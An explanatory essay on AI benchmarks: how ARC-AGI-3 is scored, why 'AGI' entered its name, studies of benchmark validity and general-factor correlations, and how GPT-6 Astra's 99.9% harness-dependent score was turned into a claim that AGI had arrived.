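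Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21, so the fourth level is worth 4/21 of the game's score, or about 19 percentage points. A system that scores 36% on that level earns about 7 of those points. The total score is the average of the scores for all games.

Because of the squaring, a system that finishes every level of a six-level game in twice the baseline number of moves scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first five levels but never solves the last scores 15/21, or 71%. A score of 50% might come from a system that solves everything with about 41% more moves than the baseline, or from one that plays half the games perfectly and fails the others. So a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a system couldn't work out the games.

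According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026), restarting a level counts as a move. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that reasoning does not, however long it takes, so a system can consider thousands of possible moves before making one. This way of counting suits a definition based on how much experience a learner needs, since experience here means contact with the game. It would be less suitable for judging whether a system is cheap or fast enough to use at work.

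The formula also has no term for what a system knew before it started, although Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for it. In 2019 he recommended comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 handles this outside the formula, by keeping the games unfamiliar and discounting systems that developers have specially prepared. If either safeguard fails, a well-practiced system and a fast learner can get the same score.

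The technical report's text limits the score for a level to 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which gives about 132%. The effect is small because a separate rule caps the score for a whole game at 100%, so the discrepancy changes only how far a very efficient level can make up for an inefficient one.

### The baseline changed after launch

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026, it compared AI systems with the second-best human player on each level. On April 14 it replaced this baseline with the median player among those who completed the level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, published in November, still describes the median baseline.

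ARC Prize gave two reasons. On at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice that determined whether they could finish in the fewest moves, so one lucky player could set a standard that reasoning alone would not reach. And because each level's score was capped at 100%, a player who far outperformed the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. The foundation therefore also raised that cap to 115%.

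It reported that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. But the leading models all scored 0.5% or less at launch, and a strong system could gain much more. Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 20 moves and the median player in 30. A system that took 30 moves would have scored 44% under the old rule and would score 100% under the new one. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result in September 2026 therefore compares it with typical successful players, not the best ones.

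The foundation probably didn't change the rule to help or hurt a particular model, since none was close to either baseline in April, and the reasons it gave are sensible. But it slightly overstates what the new scale shows when it says that a score of 100% means an AI system matched the median player on every level of every game. The new limit lets a system fall a little short on one level and make up for it on others, which was the purpose of the change.

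### When "AGI" entered the name

In 2019 the test was called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. ARC Prize now writes that Chollet's paper introduced the "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence", but the paper doesn't use that name. The foundation's history page also uses "ARC-AGI" when describing events of 2019 and 2020. Chollet's online collection of the puzzles is now called "ARC-AGI", and the software index Ecosyste.ms lists "fchollet/arc" as an earlier name for it.

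The new name was in use by June 2024, when Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a competition with more than $1 million in prizes. Mitchell wrote soon afterward that they had "rebranded" the test. The new name changed what people expected of the test, although the puzzles stayed the same.

Chollet and colleagues say they added "AGI" to the test's name to avoid confusion with other benchmarks. A well-known set of school science questions, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, was also called ARC. But a name like "ARC-Grids" would have avoided the confusion too, so this reason doesn't explain the choice of "AGI". Mitchell, who admires the puzzles, disliked the new name because she didn't think solving them would necessarily lead to AGI.

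The ambition predates the name, however. In a 2019 paper, Chollet called ARC "a general artificial intelligence benchmark" and argued that it could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. He also predicted that a system that solved ARC at human level could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations. His main evidence was that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do on other mental tasks. The bar exam example showed that such relationships may not hold for machines.

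Chollet acknowledged this weakness. He called his predictions "highly speculative" and listed among the test's faults that "Test validity is not established." He wrote that an ideal test of general intelligence would show how success on it relates to success on a range of real-world tasks. He planned to study this in people first, and in machines once some of them could solve the puzzles. He also said that ARC, which later had "AGI" added to its name, was meant to test "broad" generalization, or flexibility within a wide category of tasks. In his classification, that is one step below the "extreme" generalization that he equated with general intelligence.

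### What the makers claimed and disclaimed

The promotion of the prize was much less cautious. In his launch message, Knoop (2024), in *ARC Prize*, called ARC-AGI "the only eval which measures AGI" as far as he and Chollet knew. The competition's home page soon dropped that qualification. But in January 2025, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Chollet called the first version the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence. He wrote that passing it showed that a system had some fluid intelligence, but revealed "rather little" about how close the system was to human intelligence. That July, in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said that the test "does not measure AGI" because it covers only a limited kind of problem.

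A critic could argue that the claims became smaller once the scores became higher. The dates give this charge some support:

| Date | Statement | Best AI results around that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Knoop: "the only eval which measures AGI" | 34% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Autumn 2024 | ARC Prize: "the only formal benchmark of AGI" | 48% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| January 2025 | Chollet, in Willison: a pass shows little about closeness to human intelligence | 88% on ARC-AGI-1 |
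| July 2025 | Kamradt, in Scientific American: the test "does not measure AGI" | 88% on ARC-AGI-1, under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 in May |
| April 2026 | Semafor, reporting the foundation's account: ARC-AGI-3 "will warn when true artificial general intelligence arrives" | Under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 |

The two boldest claims about the first version came before any system had done well on it, and Chollet described it modestly a few weeks after o3's result. In 2019 he said the test allowed "fair general intelligence comparisons" between machines and people. That is hard to reconcile with his later view that passing it shows little about how close a system is to human intelligence.

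The charge is still only partly fair. Chollet published his warning about validity five years before o3, and Knoop, not Chollet, wrote the boldest sentence. By 2025 there were also good technical reasons to think less of a high score, including the number of puzzles that brute force could solve. The foundation also did not become consistently more modest. An early page for *ARC-AGI-3* called it the first test "that measures human-like intelligence in AI", although at about the same time the foundation's president was denying that its existing tests could do this. The foundation seems to have moved its strong claims from each test to the next.

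A better defense of the name is that it states a goal. When the prize became a foundation, ARC Prize (2025) described itself as "a useful north star toward AGI", meaning a guide for researchers. A charity can likewise name itself after a disease it hopes to end without claiming to have a cure. This defense works well for the prize and the foundation but less well for the test. If a blood test is named after a disease, patients will assume that it detects the disease. The foundation encourages the same assumption in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, which calls the first version of the test an "AGI yardstick". The press had picked up the idea by January 2025, when McKay's headline, *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*, presented measuring AGI as the organization's purpose.

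In December 2024, Chollet said that people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could any longer create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, no single test in the series can certify AGI, and replacing a beaten test with a harder one is part of the method. But the rule doesn't specify how long or how widely designers must search before they conclude that no such tasks remain.

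The rule is also broader than the tests. Kamradt told Scientific American that there is no AGI as long as "humanity in general can still find problems" that people can solve and AI can't. Those problems don't have to be puzzles or games. If most people could learn to prepare warehouse orders in one morning and no AI system could, that failure would count against AGI as much as failure on a new version of ARC-AGI. The foundation rejects economic value as a definition of intelligence, but ordinary work can still serve as a test under its own rule.

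### Three other ambitious names

Other tests whose names suggest a general or final measure of intelligence require very different things. AGIEval, which Microsoft researchers published in 2023, consists mainly of questions from exams for people, including China's college entrance exam, the SAT, law school admission tests and lawyers' licensing exams. The AGIEval paper presents the benchmark as a way to evaluate AI models on "human-level tasks" in the pursuit of AGI, so the name can also be read as stating a goal.

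AGIEval and ARC-AGI both have "AGI" in their names, but their designs are almost opposite. Chollet tried to remove learned knowledge from ARC-AGI, while many of the exams in AGIEval depend on it. A system that has broad knowledge but learns slowly could do well on AGIEval and badly on ARC-AGI, and a system that learns quickly but lacks that knowledge could do the reverse. AGIEval also has the same problem as the bar exam, because a model can reach the right answers in a different way from people.

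The AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues gives ten percentage points to each of ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, hearing, speed and the storage of new memories. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems, the main concern of ARC-AGI, is only one of the ten. This breadth makes "AGI" a more natural name, and the score can reveal gaps that a puzzle test would miss. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored less than 60% overall and zero for storing new memories.

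The equal weights are hard to justify, however. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90%, although it couldn't learn a colleague's name from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking at the separate results as well as the total. The choice of items is also hard to justify, because a deaf adult would lose most of the ten points for hearing, yet nobody would think them less generally intelligent. The score partly measures what a typical human body and mind can do, and the theory behind it doesn't show that each item matters equally to general intelligence.

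Humanity's Last Exam, published in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, doesn't have AGI in its name, but the name suggests that nothing will be left to test after it. It contains 2,500 questions written by experts in subjects from mathematics to ancient languages. The organizers kept only questions that leading AI models had failed and expert reviewers then approved.

This filtering affects what a low score means. If a model can answer 600 of 1,000 proposed questions and the organizers discard those 600, it scores zero on the rest, although it knows as much as before. The first low scores on Humanity's Last Exam therefore showed mainly that the filter had worked. ARC Prize also looks for tasks that are hard for current AI, but it requires them to be solvable by ordinary people, so a low score at least points to something that people do better. Almost nobody could pass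 Humanity's Last Exam, because no one is an expert in so many subjects. Its organizers said that a high score would not by itself indicate AGI. If AGI means the breadth of an ordinary person's ability, a low score doesn't rule it out either, since a good electrician or nurse would get nearly every question wrong.

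## What reviews and correlation studies show about benchmark labels

Few benchmarks have "AGI" in their names, but hundreds have more modest labels, such as "reasoning" or "safety", which also stand for qualities that nobody can observe directly. Some researchers have read the papers that introduced these benchmarks to see how well the authors supported their labels. Others have compared scores to see whether benchmarks with the same label rank AI models in the same order.

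### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an OpenAI model cut them further to 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that presented a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

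For each paper, a reviewer recorded how the authors defined the quality they wanted to measure, how they chose and scored tasks, and what evidence they gave for their conclusions. About 78% of the papers included a definition. But nearly half of these definitions were of contested qualities, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all papers had a definition that researchers widely accept.

Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity. This figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About 35% compared the benchmark with others of the same kind, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Readers of the rest had little way to tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

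These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers judged the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It missed ARC-AGI, probably because ARC Prize describes its tests mainly in its own technical reports.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. They ask designers to define the quality they want to test, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of any reused material, prepare for test questions leaking into training data, use statistics, study the models' errors and justify the claim of validity. They give the example of exams that forbid calculators, which use numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark that reuses the questions can't show how well a model handles harder arithmetic.

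They also apply their advice to GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school math, but want a clearer argument for interpreting it as a test of "logical reasoning" and not only of "math problems". ARC-AGI-3 would do well on several of the recommendations, because ARC Prize created new games, kept most of them private and tested people on them. But going from puzzle games to AGI is a much larger inference than going from math problems to logical reasoning.

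In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 studies that criticize benchmarks. They consider weak validity especially troublesome when a benchmark's makers promise to measure general or universal ability. On this point they rely mainly on Raji and colleagues, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. They found the studies by following citations from well-known critiques, so the review can't show how common the problem is.

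### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

An author can define a quality carefully and still build a test that measures something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each. They labeled each benchmark based mainly on how its makers or an earlier survey had described it. Seventeen benchmarks got one of four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarization), and the other 39 got one of seven safety labels, such as bias, privacy or refusal of harmful requests.

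The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. Four no longer separated the best models from the middle of the group. The other four mostly measured whether a model gave its answer in the expected format. One of these, bAbI, came with an instruction to answer in one word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required two words, such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 got all 52 wrong.

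Desai and colleagues calculated a rank correlation for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should have a higher correlation than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

For each pair of benchmarks in a set of 37, they also tried to predict which individual questions a model would answer correctly. They first assumed that the model used one ability for both benchmarks, then that it used a separate ability for each. If the two benchmarks' labels stand for different abilities, the second assumption should give clearly better predictions.

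Except for summarization, benchmarks with different capability labels agreed as closely as benchmarks with the same label. The question-level analysis also found that two reasoning benchmarks had no more in common than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Assuming that the two benchmarks measured separate abilities improved predictions by 0.016 for the reasoning pair and by 0.011 for the mixed pair, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

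The study included no version of ARC-AGI. Desai and colleagues excluded tasks that take more than one exchange, which rules out the games of ARC-AGI-3 but not the earlier grid puzzles. Their reasoning benchmarks included GSM8K, harder math problems, US law school admission test questions and the common-sense test HellaSwag. Chollet tried to keep learned knowledge from helping on ARC-AGI. Nobody designed these other benchmarks to do that, so their failure to separate from knowledge tests doesn't show that ARC-AGI would fail too. The researchers also limited answers to multiple-choice questions to five tokens (short fragments of text). Most models therefore had no room to write out their reasoning, which may have made some reasoning benchmarks more like tests of recall.

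The result is still a problem for the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which awards separate points for knowledge and reasoning. Machines' scores on these benchmarks did not divide into those two categories.

Safety benchmarks labeled "bias" or "refusal" often disagreed with others of the same label, with many correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks judged by an AI model resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did. A good score on one bias benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another. The low agreement doesn't prove that these are bad tests, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated faults.

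### How the relabeling test works

Desai and colleagues then tested whether particular benchmarks had the wrong label. For each one, they took its average correlation with benchmarks that have a suspected alternative label and subtracted its average correlation with the others that share its present label. They ignored the sign of each correlation, since a strong negative correlation also shows that two benchmarks are related. If a bias benchmark has an average correlation of 0.50 with reasoning benchmarks and 0.35 with other bias benchmarks, the result is 0.15, which favors "reasoning".

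They repeat the calculation 5,000 times, each time with a new random mix of model families, to see how much the result depends on the choice of models. A label fails if the difference stays reliably above zero.

| Benchmark | Present label | Alternative tested | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (accuracy score) | Bias | Reasoning | 0.15 | Label failed |
| DecodingTrust-Fair | Bias | Knowledge | 0.14 | Label failed |
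| OR-Bench | Over-refusal | Reasoning, knowledge, comprehension | −0.62 to −0.52 | Label held |

The questions suggest why the first label failed. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model with a bias about men might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. This matters because OpenAI reported BBQ accuracy as its only bias benchmark when it released GPT-5.

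In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model guesses from someone's race, gender, education and other details whether they earn more than $50,000, and it is penalized if its guesses differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of inequality may therefore do worse. Scores are negatively correlated with knowledge, so renaming the benchmark a "knowledge test" would be misleading. The relabeling test is more useful for identifying a doubtful label than for choosing the right one.

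The case against BBQ is also stronger than the case against DecodingTrust-Fair, because earlier research on other data had already suggested that BBQ accuracy reflects reasoning. Desai and colleagues came to suspect DecodingTrust-Fair only after seeing its high correlations with knowledge benchmarks, and they tested that suspicion on the same data. Among dozens of benchmarks, some high correlations will appear by chance, so this result needs to be tested on a fresh set of models.

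Correlations can support a benchmark's label, as they do for OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Its scores correlated far more strongly with those of other over-refusal benchmarks than with those of any of the capability benchmarks. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse too many harmless ones, so the labels "refusal" and "over-refusal" mark a real difference.

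The same test would be hard to run on a benchmark named for AGI, because it requires several other benchmarks that deserve the label. Grouping benchmarks by name would put ARC-AGI with AGIEval, though their designs are nearly opposite. If the two ranked models differently, the test could not show which name was wrong.

### Why most benchmarks agree

In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Within a single class, the correlation nearly disappears. AI models are like the whole school, because later models are usually better than earlier ones at almost everything.

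Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to show higher correlations, since models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A correlation of 0.7 between a new "AGI" benchmark and established ones would be weak support for its name, because almost any reasonable benchmark might achieve it.

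Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this shared improvement from their comparisons. Reasoning and knowledge could be different abilities that developers have raised together, in which case scores under the two labels would rise together even if the labels were accurate. Their main findings mostly held when they analyzed models from before and after October 2024 separately, but each group still contained both weak and strong models.

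When nearly all scores rise together, it is more informative if two benchmarks with the same label rank models differently. One of them may be flawed, they may be scored differently, or the label may cover too much. Any of these should worry someone who relies on the label.

### Is there one general factor?

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden qualities that could explain many correlations, and usually find one large general factor. Several recent studies have applied this method or a similar one to AI models. Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and Zhu, in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), also checked what remained after adjusting for release date. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers the most models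 of the studies below. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a broad collection of benchmarks from 2023 onward.

| Study | Data | Main factor's share of variation | After adjusting for release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | Not tested |
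| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | About 50% | Not tested |

The percentages are not exactly comparable, partly because Zhu counts only variation that the benchmarks share, but all four studies found one dominant factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) likewise reports one factor that accounts for almost 70% of the variation, and two smaller ones.

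In people, the main factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. A higher percentage for AI models does not show that they have more general intelligence than people, because the percentage measures how closely abilities rise and fall together across a group, not how many abilities any member has or how strong they are. A group of models that were all poor at everything, but some slightly better than others, could produce a very large general factor.

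Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. In machines, the pattern could have a different cause. Suppose the company behind Clerk, the hypothetical system trained job by job, releases ten versions, each with more training in every job than the last. The versions would rank in the same order on every job benchmark, and a factor analysis would find one dominant factor. But the company would have trained each skill separately, and the tenth version might learn a new card game as slowly as the first.

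Epoch AI describes these possibilities as a "deep" world, where one underlying ability improves performance on everything, and a "contingent" world, where developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI's analysis found a second, borderline factor, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were relatively good at using software and relatively weak at vision and advanced math. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and the benefits had apparently not spread to math.

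Differences in model size could also produce a general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects model size, and proposes a method that separates size from more specific abilities. This weakens the case for treating the factor as a discovery about intelligence but does not refute it, because larger models might really have more general ability.

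Adjusting for release date has the same limitation. Zhu points out that the date is a proxy for better data, methods and training, so the adjustment removes real progress along with any artifact. The adjustment is useful for comparing models of about the same age, but even then the size of its effect is uncertain. In Zhu's data, the main factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 33 points to a rise of about 5.

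Krakauer thinks models have begun to specialize. On four benchmarks, the main factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. But the later group contained only four models. Krakauer also reports that after removing the main factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. However, removing a factor to which five tests contribute equally makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25 by arithmetic alone.

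### Whether work benchmarks stand apart

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require software tools. These four did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. They might have done so if work needed an ability that ordinary AI tests miss. When one work benchmark was left out, a simple average of the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in its scores. Describing the models with three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with another type of prediction method.

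This seems to conflict with Roig's finding that standard benchmarks poorly predicted performance on office tasks. But the eleven benchmarks included the other three work benchmarks, so Zhu was partly using work scores to predict work scores. Zhu did not test whether academic benchmarks alone could predict work scores as well, and none of the benchmarks was an actual job. The result gives some support to the expectation that general improvement in AI will carry over to work, but does not show that it does.

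Epoch AI suggests a more direct way to test whether there is one underlying ability, which is to find an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and check whether its scores follow the general factor. ARC-AGI-3's private games are a natural candidate. At launch, the leading models' scores were all too close to zero to compare. Once scores spread out, a strong correlation with other benchmarks would be evidence for a single ability only if developers had not trained their models on similar games, and outsiders rarely know what the training included.

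## How a 99.9% score became a claim about AGI

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led all AI models with a score of 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). On September 3, OpenAI released a model that had scored 99.9%, and its president ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era."

### What people concluded from the low scores

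By May, two newer models had done no better, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied 160 replays and concluded that the models usually identified what a single key did but failed to work out the rules of the game as a whole. In one game, Opus 4.7 had discovered by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it had to combine the two to copy a pattern. In another, it finished the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. It never recovered from that mistake on the second level, which required the real rule.

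The foundation wrote that the games require "something closer to real intelligence" and that AI agents will need the same kind of learning on unfamiliar websites and workplace software. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this "scandalous" because, it said, people reliably score above 90%. That human figure is doubtful. OpenAI later estimated from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, and the private games used for Sol's score are harder.

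### Memory between moves

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed much of Sol's failure on the harness. Sol reasons privately before it chooses a move, and the official harness deleted that reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them. For example, if it worked out that passing over a white cross turned its shape around, it had to work this out again on the next move unless it had put it in a note.

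The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. A single picture of the game takes at least 4,096 characters, one for each cell, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures. In a long game, Sol would lose the record of its first moves before the game ended.

OpenAI tested Sol again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of dropping it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

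OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is convincing because neither setting contained any information about the games. The explanation also weakens the diagnosis from May. If a model wins a level and then fails to use what it learned, it may have misunderstood the game, or the harness may have deleted its earlier reasoning. Deletion may have affected Opus 4.7 less, since Anthropic's software may have retained more of its reasoning. Sol still scored below the average tester after OpenAI changed the settings, so the harness accounted for only part of its weakness.

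Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general-purpose settings that every customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The comparison in the article's headline is also uneven, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came from the harder private ones.

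### Two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines them by what they carry forward. The standard harness keeps the notes that the model selects. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, using features that the model's developer supplies. ARC Prize published the results for six levels of reasoning effort (costs here are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars):

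| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

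The adapter lets a model look up its earlier conclusions instead of working them out again. It produced a higher score at a lower cost in every row. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter and used about half as many tokens.

News reports usually gave the two results as 62.7% and 99.9%, which are the best scores in each harness but come from different levels of effort. At high effort, Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter and 54.8% in the standard harness.

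Lost reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter. Perhaps a fuller record of past moves matters just as much. Oddly, in the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize does not explain this result, but one possible reason is that a model without private reasoning has to think in visible notes, which this harness keeps.

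The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. This requirement is debatable, because human testers did not lose their train of thought after every move. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, and the standard harness for comparing it with other models.

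With the adapter at the highest effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. At that average, Astra would need 14 or 15 moves on a level with a baseline of 30. The baseline is a median, and many testers used fewer moves, so this doesn't mean that Astra beat 96% of people. But the result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that machines able to finish the games would still need more moves than people.

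Astra's notes are further evidence that it learned the rules. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to colored mechanisms. A system that had only memorized winning moves would have no use for such notes. But the notes can't show how much Astra had practiced on similar games in training.

ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to navigate, another to fight and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The foundation treats these results separately because the human testers had no such tools.

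Astra was expensive by the standards of ordinary work. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### A comparison across two harnesses

The most misleading use of the 99.9% figure was to set it beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage did this. Astra's score came from the provider adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, so the 92-point gap reflected both a better model and a better memory. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which reduces the gap to 55 points. Even this comparison assumes that ARC Prize did not change the standard harness between July and September.

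The Next Web's headline overstates the harness's role. If the harness were the main reason for the 99.9%, Sol should have come close to that score when OpenAI gave it similar memory settings, but it reached only 38.3%, and on easier games. A fair comparison with memory preserved would probably show a gain of more than 60 points, most of it due to the model.

The Next Web also objects that an assembled system, rather than the model OpenAI sells, earned the score. But its article says any developer can turn on the same features, so customers can buy something close to what ARC Prize tested.

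The same article reports that the ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published announcement. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" to rerun an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves. That charge doesn't fit this score well, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and published all twelve results. OpenAI advertised the best of the twelve, but the lowest result with the adapter was 96.7%.

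### From the score to "the AGI era"

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The sentence doesn't mention the harness.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious at the press briefing than his closing line suggests. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

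Brockman was similarly vague in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the announcement. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. The interviewer wondered whether AGI would require a model that keeps learning, or whether writing things down was enough. Brockman called the design of the memory a detail, but it made a 36-point difference on ARC-AGI-3 at the highest reasoning effort.

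The claim became firmer in the press. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, left his doubts out of the headline. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, explained AGI with the work-based definition in OpenAI's Charter, so readers could easily take a high score on a learning test as evidence for a claim about work. Some coverage was more careful. Buntz put the standard score in the headline and reported that saturating the benchmark does not prove AGI.

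On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, which Huang mentioned when he praised the model. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already announced AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In August, he had told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone.

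### The replies

ARC Prize described Astra as a "step-function change" in what AI models can do, but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they lack the complexity of the real world. Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, wrote separately that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

A supporter of the AGI claim could fairly find this unsatisfying. The foundation defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns, and Astra needed fewer moves than a typical successful player on nearly every level, so it passed the part of the definition that the foundation had found a way to measure. But the definition covers far more than one kind of game, and ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

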